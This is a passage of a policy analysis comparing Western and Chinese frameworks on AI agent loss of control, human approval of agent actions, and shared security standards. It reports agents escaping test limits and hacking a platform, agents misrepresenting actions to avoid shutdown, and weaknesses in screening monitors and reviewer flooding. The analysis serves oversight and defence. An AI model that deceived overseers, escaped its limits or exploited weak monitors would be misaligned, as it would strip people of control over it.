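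Apollo says that its boundaries are approximate. The scheme also sorts events largely by the damage they do rather than by how much control people lose. An agent that ignored every order to stop but only sent a few trivial emails would count as a deviation, though its owner could reasonably say they had lost control of it. A future in which people survive but can never again overrule their machines is hard to place, because the loss of control is permanent but humanity is not extinct. The three terms still help show which events a government document is about.

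### How each body words it

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write about "goal misalignment" and never use the phrase "loss of control". They use the term for cases in which an agent finds a loophole or takes extreme action because nobody enforced clear boundaries. They add that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", including hiding their true capabilities and intentions. This may happen when an agent "misrepresents its actions to avoid shut down or constraint".

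That last phrase could come from a paper on human extinction, but the agencies don't discuss what happens if the agent succeeds. Their heading on "rogue agents" covers those that an attacker has compromised, and their description of large-scale misbehaviour that is hard to contain also begins with an attacker. Their guidance therefore deals mostly with agents deviating from their intended behaviour.

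*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition of loss of control in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The definition covers the risk that people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off, and lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes.

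Barrett and colleagues also quote the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2025 edition describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", which is a much stricter definition than the EU's. A model that ignored one stop command in a hundred would meet the EU definition, because nobody could reliably shut it down, but it wouldn't meet the report's as long as somebody could still cut its power.

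The report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system undermines human control. In the passive kind, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the system has worked well for so long. A small example is a clerk who approves every payment without opening the invoice, which security software would not flag.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on whether people can still oversee AI systems. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. It adds that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. An organisation that only buys finished software cannot act at that stage.

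### Whether Chinese texts mean the same thing

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is 失控, literally "lose control". In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military-law scholar Li Qiang writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. Li's examples include at least three uses of it.

TC260's Framework 2.0 describes something close to Apollo's strict sense of loss of control. It warns that AI might suddenly become far more intelligent than expected, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. The EU code describes most of the same risks, but its definition doesn't mention self-awareness. A system that isn't self-aware could still resist being switched off, so a test for self-awareness might miss the danger.

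Framework 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to mean losing control of knowledge about weapons. This could happen even if the AI itself stayed under control, for example if an obedient chatbot answered a terrorist's questions. The EU code treats weapons as a separate risk from loss of control.

The third use comes from a 2025 Chinese white paper on agents, which describes "behavioral loss of control" as an agent leaving its intended course because of a badly specified goal, poor management of resources or gradual drift. This is usually closer to deviation. The Chinese official who explained the Implementation Opinions probably meant something similar when naming loss of control over agents' behaviour as a security risk.

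Li's definition covers both mild and extreme cases. It counts AI as out of control if it fails to operate as people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. The invoice agent's double payment would count under the first condition even if its owner could stop the agent immediately, but it wouldn't count under the EU definition.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's actions as well as supporting it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The second test would work badly for agents, because people use them to avoid ordering each step, so almost any agent would fail it in normal use.

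The Chinese and Western texts therefore agree most about the extreme cases. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0. Hong told China Daily that the framework brings China closer to international norms. Sheehan and Singer add that, for the Communist Party, losing human control of AI also means losing the Party's control of it. That may explain some of Beijing's interest, but the passage on AI competing with humanity would make sense under any government. Officials who agree to "prevent loss of control" would still need to check whether they mean shutting down a model, removing weapons data from its training or correcting an office agent's mistakes.

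### What each document requires

Strong language about loss of control often comes with weak obligations.

| Document or body | Who it addresses | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Organisations that build, sell or run agents | Access limits, monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions | Advice |
| TC260 Framework 2.0 | Mainly Chinese developers, standards bodies and regulators | Emergency stops, final human authority and regular tests | Non-binding, though standards may follow |
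| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable models | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties |
| AISI's programme | Frontier developers | Cooperation on best practice | Voluntary |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and the public | Nothing; it reviews evidence | None |

The EU code comes closest to a legal requirement. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The Act still binds companies that refuse to sign. CSET explains that signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber abilities and harmful manipulation. They must reduce any risk that is too high and reassess it until it is acceptable.

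This safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and does not cover AI systems. It therefore does not require a company that builds an agent on someone else's model to check whether the agent can be stopped.

Framework 2.0 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations, and its first principle for trustworthy AI is that people keep the final decision at critical stages. The English translation sometimes sounds firmer than the Chinese original. In Li's glossary, the English text says developers "will be required" to test regularly for loss of control, while the Chinese says only that they test regularly.

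AISI wants to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards. It says it isn't trying to impose requirements on them.

### The case for keeping to observed threats

Cyber agencies have good reasons to leave the extreme cases to others. Their advice is credible because much of it comes from break-ins they have investigated, and they already have many of those to handle. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British Prime Minister said that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham gave no totals, and some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. But if the trend is real, moving analysts to work on hypothetical disasters would leave fewer people to handle the growing number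 of attacks.

Advice also has to be useful to its readers. A hospital can quickly remove an agent's access to patient records, but it has no control over a laboratory elsewhere that trains a model to improve itself. If the six agencies had added a chapter on human extinction, many security managers would probably have skipped it, and some might have taken the rest of the guidance less seriously.

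Another reason is that the same measures often work whatever the cause. Apollo argues that nobody can yet measure AI systems' abilities and tendencies well enough to base systematic governance on them. It recommends looking instead at where a system operates, what its tools let it do and what permissions it has, and its proposals include least privilege. The joint guidance therefore already contains much of what Apollo would do first about loss of control.

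The agencies could also extend a method they already recommend, System Theoretic Process Analysis, to loss of control, as Barrett and colleagues do. On this approach, people lose control when a system leaves its safe limits because whatever should have kept it there failed to, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Barrett and colleagues work through the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They don't try to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, and they say it is an open question whether the method would work for superintelligence.

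The weakest part of the case is the assumption that society is safe if each organisation is. Apollo describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly capable system has enough access and resources for a single failure to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. An AI system might create that state by exploiting security flaws to expand its own access, but people could also create it. Thousands of banks, hospitals and power companies might each give their agents slightly more access every year, for sensible reasons, and many of those agents might use the same model. A fault in that model could then affect all of them, which no single organisation's risk assessment would show.

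Security agencies sometimes act before a threat appears. In March 2025 the NCSC set a timetable, ending in 2035, for replacing encryption that future quantum computers might break. It acted early because replacing the encryption takes years and stolen data can't be taken back. Similar reasoning applies to an AI failure that might be irreversible, although experts understand what a quantum computer would do to encryption much better than they understand how people might lose control of AI.

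### The case that only security agencies could respond

Suppose the agent that copied itself onto rented servers had spread to a dozen countries. Its developer could withdraw the model from customers but couldn't reach the copies. AISI could explain what the model was able to do. National cyber agencies, which have incident teams, secret intelligence and partners abroad, would do most of the work of finding the copies, warning the servers' owners and blocking the traffic.

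Security agencies would handle a loss of control better if they had prepared for it. Most plans for a cyberattack assume that a person or a government is behind it, with a motive that investigators can work out and a bank account that someone can freeze. An agent acting without orders might have neither, and defenders might not know in the first few hours that they were dealing with one. On this view, loss of control belongs in security planning however unlikely it is, because no one else would be able to respond in an emergency.

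Intelligence services also have a suitable method, "indications and warning", in which analysts list the signs they would expect to see before an attack and then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adapts the method to AI, and the possible signs it discusses include AI systems deceiving their human operators. The joint guidance already tells organisations to look for deception. A national agency could collect those organisations' reports and notice if the same model was deceiving people in many places.

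The stronger claim, sometimes made, that security agencies hold the only emergency powers that would matter is mostly wrong if "powers" means legal authority. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including a lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also notes that companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. In 2026 an American export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, and the European Commission can order a model off the market, but neither power belongs to a cyber agency.

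The argument for counting loss of control as a security risk is much stronger when it rests on what each agency can do. Regulators can order a company to withdraw a model, but they would need cyber agencies to help find copies of it on the internet. Cyber agencies usually can't order a withdrawal themselves, so an emergency plan would need to involve both and be written in advance.

The British government has started to address loss of control and security together. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement that people must always be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. It also promised £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, and described a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within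 24 hours. It is unclear whether an agent that escaped by itself would count as an attack, and the committee lists the lack of mandatory AI incident reporting as another gap.

### Incidents and tests in 2026

Agents exceeded their limits in 2026, which weakens the claim that loss of control is purely speculative. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in the House of Commons, wrote to the UK government about the July breach of Hugging Face in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). According to the letter, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unapproved message board, then hacked the platform. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they acted autonomously during safety testing.

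AISI's own incident that month was milder in one respect, because AISI had given its agents internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that agents acted against real systems in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after tightening its security and reconsidering how it designs tests. The NCSC helped with this work, so the two bodies already cooperate on such incidents.

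Both incidents were probably deviations on Apollo's scale. They show that agents can cross boundaries without an outside attacker, but not that people were unable to stop the agents. Tests of hacking ability are also weak evidence of how often an office agent would do anything similar.

AISI's research on oversight deals more directly with whether control is getting harder. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. They drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups, as well as a literature review and internal analysis. Such a forecast depends heavily on whom the researchers interview, and people who work on AI safety may be more worried than most.

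The institute then checked the forecast against its own pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, tracks the properties that allow people to catch an agent when it does something undesirable. Many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This is stronger evidence than the interviews because it comes from testing the models, though the same institute made the forecast and chose what to measure.

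A model that is harder to oversee might still behave well, but people would have less reason to be sure of that. In a letter of 29 November, which Burnham quoted at the hearing, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

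The December finding also matters for the narrower problem the six agencies chose. To detect deception, they advise organisations to compare what an agent says it intends with what it does, and to check its reports against the system's logs. Those checks will become less dependable if newer models are harder to monitor, and the furniture maker may get such a model in a routine update to its accounting software. A payment limit enforced by the bank would still work, even if nobody could tell what the agent was trying to do.

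## Whether a human can approve what agents do

Human approval works only when the person approving is paying attention. Nearly every framework requires it for some actions, but they differ on who chooses those actions, and ENISA argues that some decisions can't wait for a committee. Evidence from coding agents and experiments suggests that people get worse at checking when requests are frequent and usually fine. Approval is therefore probably most useful for a small number of irreversible actions.

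### Who decides which actions need approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the people who design or run the system, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. An agent that wrongly classifies a deletion as harmless would probably also classify it as needing no approval. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. They accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and add a person when the stakes are high. Agents built on the same model may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

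The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. This is compatible with the first rule as long as the agent can add requests for approval but can't remove any. Ordinary software has to enforce the list of actions that need approval, and the list has to cover workarounds. If payments above £5,000 need approval, an agent could split a £20,000 bill into five payments of £4,000, so the company should also limit the daily total.

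IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and for any others that users choose. Unusual actions can include those that no designer thought to list, such as taking a delivery route twice the normal length. IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and that for complex work the reviewer may need to edit the agent's plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

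One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It can read files freely but needs the developer's permission to change them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a particular command can last much longer. If a developer has allowed a command that fetches documentation, and CodeBuddy later proposes a version that also writes an unexpected file, it can prompt the developer again.

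Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk uses and doesn't generally require approval of each action. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under this article alone, a recruitment agent could rank a thousand CVs without a person approving each score, if the staff in charge could really intervene. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

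China's Implementation Opinions divide decisions into those only the user can make, those the agent can make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make on its own. In Geopolitechs' translation, users also keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them. That authority is of little use after the agent has done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

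The Chinese policy doesn't assign particular actions to the three groups. It leaves to later rules whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans, which are questions raised in the commentary with the translation. It is also unclear who the "user" is at work, because the Chinese wording seems to be written for a consumer with a phone assistant. If the furniture maker's clerk wants to let the invoice agent pay without asking and the owner doesn't, the six agencies would leave the decision to whoever is responsible for running the system.

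TC260 has considered a stricter rule for some cases. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes a proposed standard on how agents process data that would include "mandatory human dual verification where necessary". This rule would apply to high-impact cases involving critical infrastructure, state bodies or automated high-risk operations. "Dual verification" presumably means that two people check the action, although "where necessary" is open to interpretation.

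A second reviewer helps most when they work independently of the first. If each misses one bad request in five, together they will miss only one in 25. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, they will still miss about one in five.

In April 2026 the two-person rule was still a proposal. The Cyberspace Administration had separately proposed a mandatory national standard for agent applications, and the telecoms company China Mobile was leading the drafting. The proposed standard covers emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. According to SESEC, critics objected that the definition of an agent was unclear and that the technology might be too immature for binding rules.

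### The Authority Gap

Many large organisations send proposed changes to their computer systems to a change advisory board, which considers whether a change might break something. An autonomous attack may allow only a few minutes to respond, and ENISA calls the inability of these boards to approve a response in that time the "Authority Gap". Its answer is autonomous patching, in which software installs a fix without waiting for the board. ENISA describes this as weighing the risk that an update causes downtime against the "near-certainty of an AI-driven breach".

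"Near-certainty" is too strong for most individual flaws, but the comparison is sensible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one automatic update in 200 breaks a hospital's booking system at a cost of £20,000, an average of £100 per update. If waiting a week for the board to meet carries a one in 1,000 chance of a break-in that costs £2 million, the average cost of waiting is £2,000, so the hospital should patch immediately. For a system with no internet connection, the chance might be one in 100,000 and the average cost of waiting only £20, so the hospital should wait for the board. A real hospital would find the chance of a break-in very hard to estimate, and it couldn't rely on average costs to decide on an update that might stop a ventilator.

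In the same paper, ENISA asks for "human-gated" AI workflows in incident response and for human review of how defenders prioritise incidents. This is compatible with the rest of the paper because people and software can make different decisions at different times. If malware infects a hospital computer, software could disconnect the computer within a minute. Staff could spend the next few hours working out whether the attacker took patient records and what to write in the warning that European law requires within 24 hours. The board could decide beforehand which systems may patch themselves and when the software should restore the old version.

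ENISA doesn't set out this division of labour explicitly, but its separate recommendations fit it well. People would stay in charge mostly by approving rules in advance instead of individual actions. This could also satisfy the six agencies, which want prior approval for high-impact actions but concede that agents can outpace human monitoring. The two positions still conflict if an urgent fix affects a critical system and nobody has approved a rule that covers the fix.

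### How people approve in practice

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence on approval because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. The figure doesn't show how many users read the requests, and most of the proposed actions were probably harmless. But people who approve requests that often can easily stop reading them.

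Anthropic responded by having another model screen the actions, similar to the six agencies' idea of a secondary agent that checks tasks against policy. In a test on 52 real cases where the coding agent had overstepped its instructions, the screening model missed 17 per cent. A tired person may well miss more, but that error rate is too high for approving bank payments.

Users also give agents more freedom over time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to now watch for trouble instead of checking each step in advance.

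That is a reasonable way to supervise code, since a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but it works much less well for payments. The figures also come from the company that sells the agent, and from users who are often well qualified to judge its work.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which IMDA draws on for its scale of human involvement, treats an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. Anthropic's figures suggest that autonomy also grows through habit. The furniture maker might decide in January that its clerk must approve every payment, then discover in June that the clerk had switched on automatic approval months earlier. To make its decision last, the company has to prevent the clerk from changing that setting.

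Experiments show more directly that people accept wrong answers from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, so training, which IMDA recommends for reviewers, doesn't solve the problem by itself.

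The effort required to reject an action also affects whether reviewers approve it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. IMDA suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions give a written justification before they approve or reject. The experiment suggests that asking for one in both cases is important, because requiring it only for rejections would encourage people to approve.

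Neither experiment tested people who approve an agent's actions all day. The doctors also saw far more errors than a good agent would make. Rarer errors would probably make reviewers less alert, so the problem could be worse in an office.

### Four hundred actions a day

Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions a day and a clerk spends one minute reviewing each. The clerk needs six hours and 40 minutes without breaks, which is nearly a whole working day. If 20 of the actions are irreversible, mostly payments, and the company escalates only those, the clerk can spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour and 40 minutes.

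The table compares the two arrangements. It assumes that one in 100 actions is a mistake, for reversible and irreversible actions alike, and that the clerk catches half of the mistakes in a one-minute check and nine in ten in a five-minute check.

| | Clerk checks everything | Clerk checks only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked per day | 400 | 20 |
| Clerk's time per day | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
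| Irreversible mistakes that get through | One every 10 working days | One every 50 working days |
| Reversible mistakes that get through | 1.9 a day | 3.8 a day |

Escalating only irreversible actions doubles the reversible mistakes that get through but cuts the irreversible ones by four-fifths. This is worthwhile if the company finds and corrects the reversible mistakes in time, and the clerk now has five spare hours to look for them. The result depends on the assumed catch rates. But even if five minutes of checking caught no more mistakes than one minute, the same number of irreversible mistakes would get through as before, and the clerk would still save most of the day.

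The proportion of irreversible actions varies a lot between agents. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it studied on its developer platform appeared irreversible. An invoice agent would have a higher proportion because its job is to make payments.

It can also be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. A change to a supplier's bank details looks like ordinary data entry and is easy to undo until the next payment goes to the wrong account, so the company should escalate it too. Similarly, anyone can delete a harmful note in the agent's memory, but it may go unnoticed for weeks.

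The company would also want to know whether the clerk is really checking. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because low rejection rates and fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving without thinking. But in this example, a perfect reviewer would reject only one request in 100, or about one a week, so a clerk who approved everything would look almost the same for the first month. The company could learn more by occasionally inserting a fake bad invoice and seeing whether the clerk rejects it, which would also replace the assumed catch rates with measured ones.

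An attacker can exploit the clerk's limited time. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* recommends adjusting human oversight to the risk, with software handling low-risk decisions and people validating high-risk ones. It also warns that attackers may flood reviewers with requests until they rush their approvals, a threat that American companies had raised with Singapore's CSA. If a hijacked agent sent the clerk 200 payments in an afternoon, the clerk might miss a false one. The company could cap the queue at 30 a day, refuse the rest automatically and alert the owner, though a few suppliers might then be paid a day late.

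Limits that don't depend on anyone's attention are still necessary. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts expect credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms to keep agents under control. These may or may not be enough for much more powerful systems, but a ceiling would help the furniture maker. If the bank stops the agent from paying out more than £10,000 a day, a false invoice for £40,000 won't be paid even if the clerk approves it.

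## Whether different frameworks can share the same security controls

Most technical safeguards for agents work the same way under different frameworks, so a company can usually build them once. A daily payment limit, for example, works the same way in London and Shanghai, whatever the local agency calls the risk it reduces. Conflicts mostly arise when a safeguard depends on someone outside the company, such as a body that issues identities to agents, an official who wants to read the logs, or a government that distrusts a supplier.

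### Four safeguards that most agencies recommend

Least privilege is the easiest control to share. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want an agent to receive credentials for a high-impact action only when it needs them. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, by Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) at China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, proposes a way to test much the same thing. Testers would give an agent read-only access, try to make it change or delete something, and check that it asks a person for permission that expires after one use. Baker McKenzie lists access controls and separation between environments among the measures from Singapore's CSA. AIIA (2026), a Chinese industry alliance, reports that OpenClaw pilots in finance, manufacturing and government use private systems, isolated networks and minimal permissions. A system that followed the six agencies'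 advice would probably pass China Mobile's permission test with few changes.

Agent identity is also a similar technical problem across frameworks. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, explained the problem in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. Its members report that private equity firms have AI assistants that log in to email and document systems as one of the partners. Some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of those agents approves a fraudulent claim, the log lists the adjuster as the approver.

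Besides separate keys for each agent, the six agencies want organisations to keep a registry of agents, refuse access to any agent not on it, and regularly check the registry against the agents actually running. China's new technical documents on connecting agents similarly require two agents to verify each other's identity before they interact, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026).

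The six agencies want readable logs of which tools an agent used, what it retrieved and how its privileges changed. Han and colleagues would check that each entry has a session number, a user and a time in milliseconds, that nobody can alter it, and that the company keeps it for at least six months. The EU's AI Act sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use high-risk systems. One log format could therefore work under all three, with some care over what it records. The six agencies want to monitor prompts and internal reasoning, which may contain passwords, while Han and colleagues want sensitive inputs kept out of the log when a person takes over a high-risk operation. Software that masks sensitive details before writing the log would satisfy both.

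Vetting tools and suppliers follows the same pattern. The six agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, backed by bills of materials. Han and colleagues would test such a list by trying to load a code library that isn't on it. They would also connect a tool whose description doesn't match what it does and check whether the agent detects the mismatch.

These similarities come from a common source, the security organisation OWASP. CSA used its work, the six agencies refer readers to its lists of threats, and Han and colleagues design their simulated attacks to cover its ten main risks for agents. OWASP has given engineers in rival countries a shared vocabulary, which is very useful for a company that has to satisfy several of those countries. But agencies that work from the same list can all overlook a threat that it omits.

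### Disputes over registries, logs, suppliers and content

The six agencies and the Chinese ministry both want a registry of agents, but they differ on who runs it. Under the joint guidance, the organisation that uses the agents keeps the list and decides what each agent may do. In the Chinese scheme, an outside registration provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it and assigns it a unique identity code. The provider can later suspend or revoke that identity.

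A company could use both, with the code showing outsiders whose agent it is and the internal registry setting its permissions. If an unknown purchasing agent contacted the furniture maker, the owner could use the outside registry to look up who was responsible for it, which no private list would show. But if an outsider suspended a code, perhaps by mistake or under political pressure, a company's agents might stop working with other firms' agents.

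Conflicts over access to logs are harder to resolve because they involve existing law. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. EU data protection law restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. A multinational that collects every agent's logs in one security centre could therefore break the law in one country by following good security practice in another.

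Sending a summary instead of the protected records may not help, because TC260 has been considering a standard under which summaries and other data derived from those records need the same protection as the originals, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). This resembles the taint tracing in CSA's draft, where a summary of an untrusted document remains untrusted. Engineers could use the same labelling software for both purposes, but in China the software might also block a report to head office.

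Governments can agree on how to vet suppliers and still approve different ones. The joint guidance tells organisations to check that components come from "trusted sources", without naming any country. China's Implementation Opinions favour domestic technology, and some American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, don't offer their models in mainland China. A company there will usually need a different model, and it can't assume that model will resist hidden instructions as well as the one it replaces.

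The frameworks differ most on content. Han and colleagues test whether an agent produces violent or pornographic material or encourages self-harm, and few Western companies would object to those tests. The Implementation Opinions go further and require agents to follow "mainstream societal values". A company can add a filter for its Chinese service without weakening any other safeguard, but installing the same filter worldwide for convenience would be a mistake.

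### Standards that could carry the shared part

Guidance such as "limit the agent's access" leaves a lot to interpretation. A technical standard can turn it into a requirement that an engineer can check, and companies in several countries can then use the same wording in contracts. The most promising candidate for a shared standard among the UK and its allies began as a British document.

In January 2025 the UK's science and technology department published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and include securing the supply chain, keeping people responsible for the system and monitoring its behaviour. The government wanted the code to become an international standard, so it took it to ETSI, a standards body with members from many countries. ETSI based a technical specification on the code, and then a European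 Standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

The six agencies list both the code and the ETSI standard as further reading in the joint guidance. This is a mild endorsement, but it comes from American as well as British agencies. The standard covers AI in general, so a company would still need the joint guidance or something similar for problems such as agents that delegate work to each other.

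EN 304 223 also doesn't settle what EU law requires. Under the AI Act, a company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows "harmonised" standards that the Commission has listed for that purpose. A joint committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is working on those standards, including one on cyber security.

ISO and IEC together publish international standards on AI. *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议* (Yang, 2024) quotes one that defines an agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. That could include a fairly simple robot vacuum cleaner, so the definition is too broad for deciding which systems need the controls in the joint guidance. Independent auditors in many countries can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, which makes it attractive to multinationals. The certificate shows that the company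 has a process for managing risks, but not that a particular agent can resist a hidden instruction.

Two Chinese-led projects are much more specific about testing. In 2025, the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation based in Geneva, published a standard for testing the security of a single agent while it runs. Ant Group, Tsinghua University and China Telecom led the drafting, with some foreign participants. The standard covers the agent's inputs and outputs, model, memory, tools and document retrieval. Companies can choose to use it, but no regulator has to accept the results.

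The other is China Mobile's benchmark, which has 55 metrics. Ten cover the model, 14 cover its interactions, nine cover its behaviour over time, and 22 cover basic security such as keys, plug-ins and logs. Each metric is the percentage of test cases that the agent passes. The tester combines the metrics into a score for each of the four groups, then combines those scores into a total out of 100. A score of 80 or more means low risk, and a score below 60 means high risk.

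The weights are adjustable, so totals are hard to compare. With equal weights, an agent that scored 95, 90 and 90 on the first three groups but only 50 on basic security would total 81.25, which is in the low-risk range. If a cautious bank gave basic security 40 per cent of the weight and the other groups 20 per cent each, the same agent would total 75, which is in the medium range. The levels also depend on whether the agent has serious flaws, and an agent that scores 85 with one high-risk flaw doesn't fit any of the three descriptions. Han and colleagues warn that people may mistake a score for proof of security.

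One of the 55 metrics also checks whether the company has publicly registered its algorithm. A British agent could pass every attack test and still lose marks because its developer never needed to register it in China. A foreign company using the benchmark could leave that metric out.

China Mobile's benchmark is only an internet draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless it is renewed. China Mobile's expires on 6 January 2027. The draft *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are mainly from Huawei, was renewed with an update in October, but the IETF has not adopted it. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also a draft, expired in May.

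The US has mostly started with agent identity. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how businesses could identify agents and control what they may do. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) explains that NIST wants to build a demonstration with commercial products and turn the lessons into a practical guide. Also in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a wider initiative on agent standards, which relies on industry to lead much of the work.

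| Document or project | Main authors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | UK science and technology department | Voluntary code, January 2025 |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI's committee on securing AI | Published European Standard, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Joint committee of ISO and IEC | Published standard, voluntary, open to certification |
| Agent test standard | World Digital Technology Academy | Published in 2025, voluntary |
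| 55-metric benchmark | China Mobile | Individual internet draft |
| Security requirements for agents | Mainly Huawei | Individual internet draft |
| Agent identity project | NIST | Concept paper, with a practical guide planned |

For now, the ETSI standard is the strongest candidate for a shared set of controls in Europe and the other allied countries, because it is finished and has official support. The Chinese-led tests cover agents in much more detail. An engineer could sensibly take requirements from the ETSI standard and attack cases from the Chinese-led tests, whatever their legal status.

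### China's agent protocol and the alternatives

Agents also need a common format for exchanging requests. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, a server gives the agent a list of tools and the agent calls the ones it needs. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. *Agent Protocol Comparison MCP A2A and ANP*, from W3C, the web's main standards body, describes how one agent publishes an overview of its abilities and another sends it part of a task.

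China has its own series of protocols for AI agents, the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP), which consists of seven documents numbered GB/Z 185. The industry ministry says that the China Electronics Standardization Institute and more than 70 companies wrote them under its guidance. It argues that a separate protocol is needed because the foreign protocols MCP and A2A have emerged without any international consensus and don't fully meet industry's needs. AIP covers communication between agents, as A2A does, and the use of tools, as MCP does. Two of its parts cover identity codes and how to manage them.

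MCP and A2A don't depend on a national registration provider, and companies can generally connect them to the login systems they already use. This makes adoption easier, but it doesn't provide a common way to establish who is responsible for a stranger's agent.

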